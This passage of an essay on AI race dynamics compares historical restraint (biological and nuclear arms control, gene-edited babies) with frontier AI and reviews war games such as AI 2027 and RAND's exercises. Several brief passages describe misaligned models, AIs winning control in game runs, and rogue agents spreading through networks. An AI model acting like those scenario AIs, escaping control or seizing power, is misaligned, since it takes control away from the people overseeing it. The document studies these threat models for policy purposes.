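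But the cheating gained the Soviet Union very little. Germs are hard to aim and slow to act, and the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that honoured the treaty in those years was in more danger than it knew, though it kept its international standing. With AI, a rival that had held back might never be able to catch up if another country hid the scale of its programme for 14 years, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

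### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would have inspected every country, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections arranged later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out.

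Each government had reasons to reject the sequence the other wanted. The United States would lose its monopoly with no guarantee in return if it disarmed first. Accepting inspections first would expose the Soviet Union's own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris within days.

Later agreements required less. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from their fallout, so the ban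 covered roughly the tests that could be detected without inspectors. France and China refused to sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. Dozens of others had the industry to build them but chose not to, many of them protected by an alliance with the United States. South Africa built six and later dismantled them.

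Making fuel for nuclear bombs requires large, distinctive plants, which helps inspectors, though they missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years of warning and didn't stop it, so detecting cheating is of limited use unless somebody is willing to act.

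### Edited babies

In the 2010s CRISPR, a cheap gene-editing tool, made it practical to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use such embryos in pregnancies until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Dozens of countries already prohibited it.

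In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A journalist had just found his entry in a public register of clinical trials. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and hadn't publicly raised the alarm. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

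Someone else did go first, but no race followed. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 met resistance from his own health ministry, and by the end of 2025 nobody else had publicly confirmed a birth. The reward for going ahead is small, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. The reward may grow if companies learn to sell more than the prevention of rare diseases. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study the technique.

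### How AI compares

| Technology | Commercial value | Who could do it | Visibility of the work | Time to respond to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low at first, high within a few years | A few dozen laboratories | Fairly low, but scientists talked | Years |
| Biological weapons | None | Many states | Very low | Years |
| Nuclear weapons | None for bombs, high for power | A few states, later dozens | High for tests and fuel plants | Years |
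| Edited babies | Low so far | Many clinics | Low until a birth | Decades |
| Frontier AI | Very high | A handful of companies, with others close behind | High for data centres, low for software | Possibly months |

The entries are rough judgements, but AI's commercial value looks like the biggest obstacle to restraining it. OpenAI alone takes in billions of dollars a quarter, far more than anyone has made from anthrax. There is also less time to discover violations. Western governments took 14 years to learn the scale of the Soviet germ programme, and the delay didn't ruin the countries that kept the treaty. In Chan and colleagues' example, the whole intelligence explosion might take only 17 months.

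Restraint is easier because there are few leading companies and they need large data centres, which are hard to hide, like the plants that make bomb fuel. Software research inside those data centres is more like the work of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, because outsiders may be able to see the building but not identify the work inside.

We can't tell from four famous cases how often restraint succeeds, because historians write about dramatic breaches and hardly anyone records the projects that people quietly dropped. The cases do suggest that rivals hold back for longer when the reward for cheating is small or others would notice quickly.

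### The case that slowing is feasible

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that restraint is much more common than people assume. Her list of valuable technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethics includes genetic engineering, nuclear weapons, nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace thinks genetic changes to humans could make countries more competitive, but countries have barely pursued them, even without an explicit agreement to hold back.

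Grace also doubts that economic incentives are as powerful as people say. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. So even a large incentive to build something doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it soon.

Penicillin was neglected, though, and nobody is neglecting AI. The vaccine example has a different weakness. A country that delays a vaccine can buy it from another country that invents it. Most of Grace's examples are like this, because a country that falls behind loses money or lives but isn't left at its rival's mercy.

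She has a stronger argument for the most dangerous kinds of AI. If a machine would probably destroy its makers, it is worth no more to them than a useless one, so they have no economic reason to build it, though they might still do so by mistake. Coordinating not to build it requires no world government, just as people need no treaty to avoid eating sand. The makers only have to see that building it would be bad for them.

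Grace thinks people often treat any force, however weak, as unstoppable, and so count a temporary delay as no delay. Vinge makes the same mistake when he writes that a ban "merely" assures that someone else will get the technology first. Even if a rival does take the lead, the ban may still delay the technology by five years, and that delay may be worthwhile.

Her list of ways to slow AI includes persuading researchers to change fields, restricting chips and publishing less. As a precedent for publishing less, she cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped keep nuclear research from Germany. His first attempt failed in 1939, when a French team published its results anyway. In 1940, after the war had made the danger much easier to believe in, American physicists and journals agreed to withhold papers.

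### The winner-take-all reply

The usual reply is that AI differs from vaccines because the first country to build superintelligence might take everything, leaving the second no chance to buy or copy the technology. The American nuclear monopoly is a partial test. For four years only the United States had the bomb, and it neither stopped the Soviet Union from building one nor took over the world. For an AI lead to be decisive, it would have to give a far greater advantage than the bomb did, or its owner would have to be far more willing to use it.

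Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) describes a study that compares the race between the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

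Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the players think it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 10 to a country and losing is worth −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the average payoff is 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits later and each gets 5. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which lowers each country's payoff by 100.

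| What the other country does | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from racing | Better choice at p = 1% | Better choice at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 5 | 10 − 110p | Race (8.9 against 5) | Hold back (5 against −1) |
| Races | −10 − 90p | −100p | Race (−1 against −10.9) | Race (−10 against −19) |

At a 1% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's prediction comes true. At 10%, it is what game theorists call an assurance game, in which neither country wants to race unless it expects the other to. With these numbers, the game changes from one to the other at a risk of about 4.5%. Verification is far more useful in an assurance game, because a country that can see its rival holding back has no reason to cheat.

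A leader who sees no danger, or who would rather risk everyone's death than come second, would still race. A company executive may also race, since they may gain a great deal from winning while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. So the winner-take-all reply is strong only if the players also think the winner would survive and stay in control.

### What players do in war games

War games let researchers watch people decide under pressure whether to hold back. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and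 gained more rigid rules in 2019.

The facilitators saw races make the simulated world less stable. They also saw players repeatedly reach international agreements, though these often came under strain. So players role-playing rivals do try to cooperate, even when the game gives every side the goal of building the technology. It's harder to say how often rivals would cooperate outside the game, where an agreement takes years to negotiate and breaking it has real consequences.

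The best-known scenario of a fast race is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which is meant as a prediction and has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recounts that by September 2027 in the story, AI does all AI research and progress is 50 times faster than when the scenario was written. The American and Chinese governments nationalise their AI efforts, and the companies stop releasing their best models. Most governments know little about this until a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*. In the slowdown ending, the leading American company discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down.

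The project also runs the scenario as a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, it has run the game more than 30 times, with players including AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

Most runs of the war game end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war. In some runs the governments do very little and the leading company ends up with their power. The project gives no count of how often players slowed down, so we can't use the results to estimate how likely a slowdown is.

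The rules also make superintelligence a likely outcome. Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values, and its abilities then grew at the pace set by the scenario. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months. If a round covers three months and progress is 50 times faster, players have half an hour to deal with 12.5 years of progress at the earlier pace. A law that took as long as California's would take four rounds.

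The starting date matters as much as the pace. The designers chose April 2027 because they thought major government intervention was unlikely before then, so players can't try intervening earlier. Their forecast is reasonable, but the game can't provide independent evidence for it because it is built into the game.

The larger a company's lead over its rivals, the longer it can pause without falling behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two American competitors are only a month behind the leader. The leader would lose its lead if it paused for more than a month while the others kept going. With a six-month lead and the same speed of takeoff, it could pause for much longer.

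In two later variants of the game, the outcome seemed to depend heavily on who was in charge and how much bargaining power they had. In the first, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause, and a participant in both games reported that the humans won easily. In the second, China took that role and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence, and little to offer an American government that didn't want a deal. That game also started only about nine months before superintelligence. These were only two games, with different players, so they don't prove much.

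In July 2026, the project's own researchers proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Axios reports that they think people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it.

### RAND's exercises

RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises are shorter. Ten to 16 players spend two hours on a two-turn crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In many runs they act as the US president's senior security advisers, discuss options and recommend a response. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

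Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China is spending $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims it already has AGI and asks for government support. Many players wanted to speed up American AI with more investment and looser energy rules.

The players' choices followed their beliefs, much as in the payoff table. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether the company's claim was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. A government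 that couldn't check might race for an advantage that doesn't exist.

The four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario began with a huge cyberattack. About a week later in the story, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks. Many players thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wished they had prepared secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure and a plan to find and shut down infected systems. Until they knew who was to blame, players disagreed sharply about how to respond, because the best response to a Chinese attack was incompatible with the best response to a rogue AI.

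This supports the case for preparing early, but it can't show that rogue AI agents are beyond control, because the scenario had already let them spread everywhere before players knew what they were. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants that similarly begin after an accident has released an AI-designed virus and caused a pandemic. Players in these scenarios can limit the damage but can't prevent the event that causes it.

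RAND's format also leaves out the rival's decisions. In Two Moonshots, every player advises the American president, so the game can't show whether China would have accepted an offer to slow down. A better test of the competition premise would put players on both sides, randomly vary the speed of takeoff and the quality of inspections, and count how often players held back. Without such a test, the games are more useful for learning why people race than for estimating how often they will.

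### How far competition rules out restraint

Vinge's claim is too strong as a general rule. Biologists kept their moratorium, most countries never built nuclear weapons, and the one scientist known to have edited babies' genes went to prison and did not start a race. But there is good support for the weaker claim that at least one side will probably go ahead when a technology seems to offer a decisive advantage and nobody can check what a rival is doing. AI could easily meet both conditions, and OpenAI and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were too short to show otherwise.

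Both conditions can change before anyone builds a superhuman machine. Inspections can expose cheating, and evidence of danger can make winning look less attractive. The value of winning depends partly on what superintelligence would be like, but governments have to decide whether to race before they know, so they act on their beliefs about it. The speed of takeoff alone doesn't determine whether restraint works, since competition could make it fail even if takeoff took thirty years, and a verified agreement could prevent an explosion that would have taken only a week.
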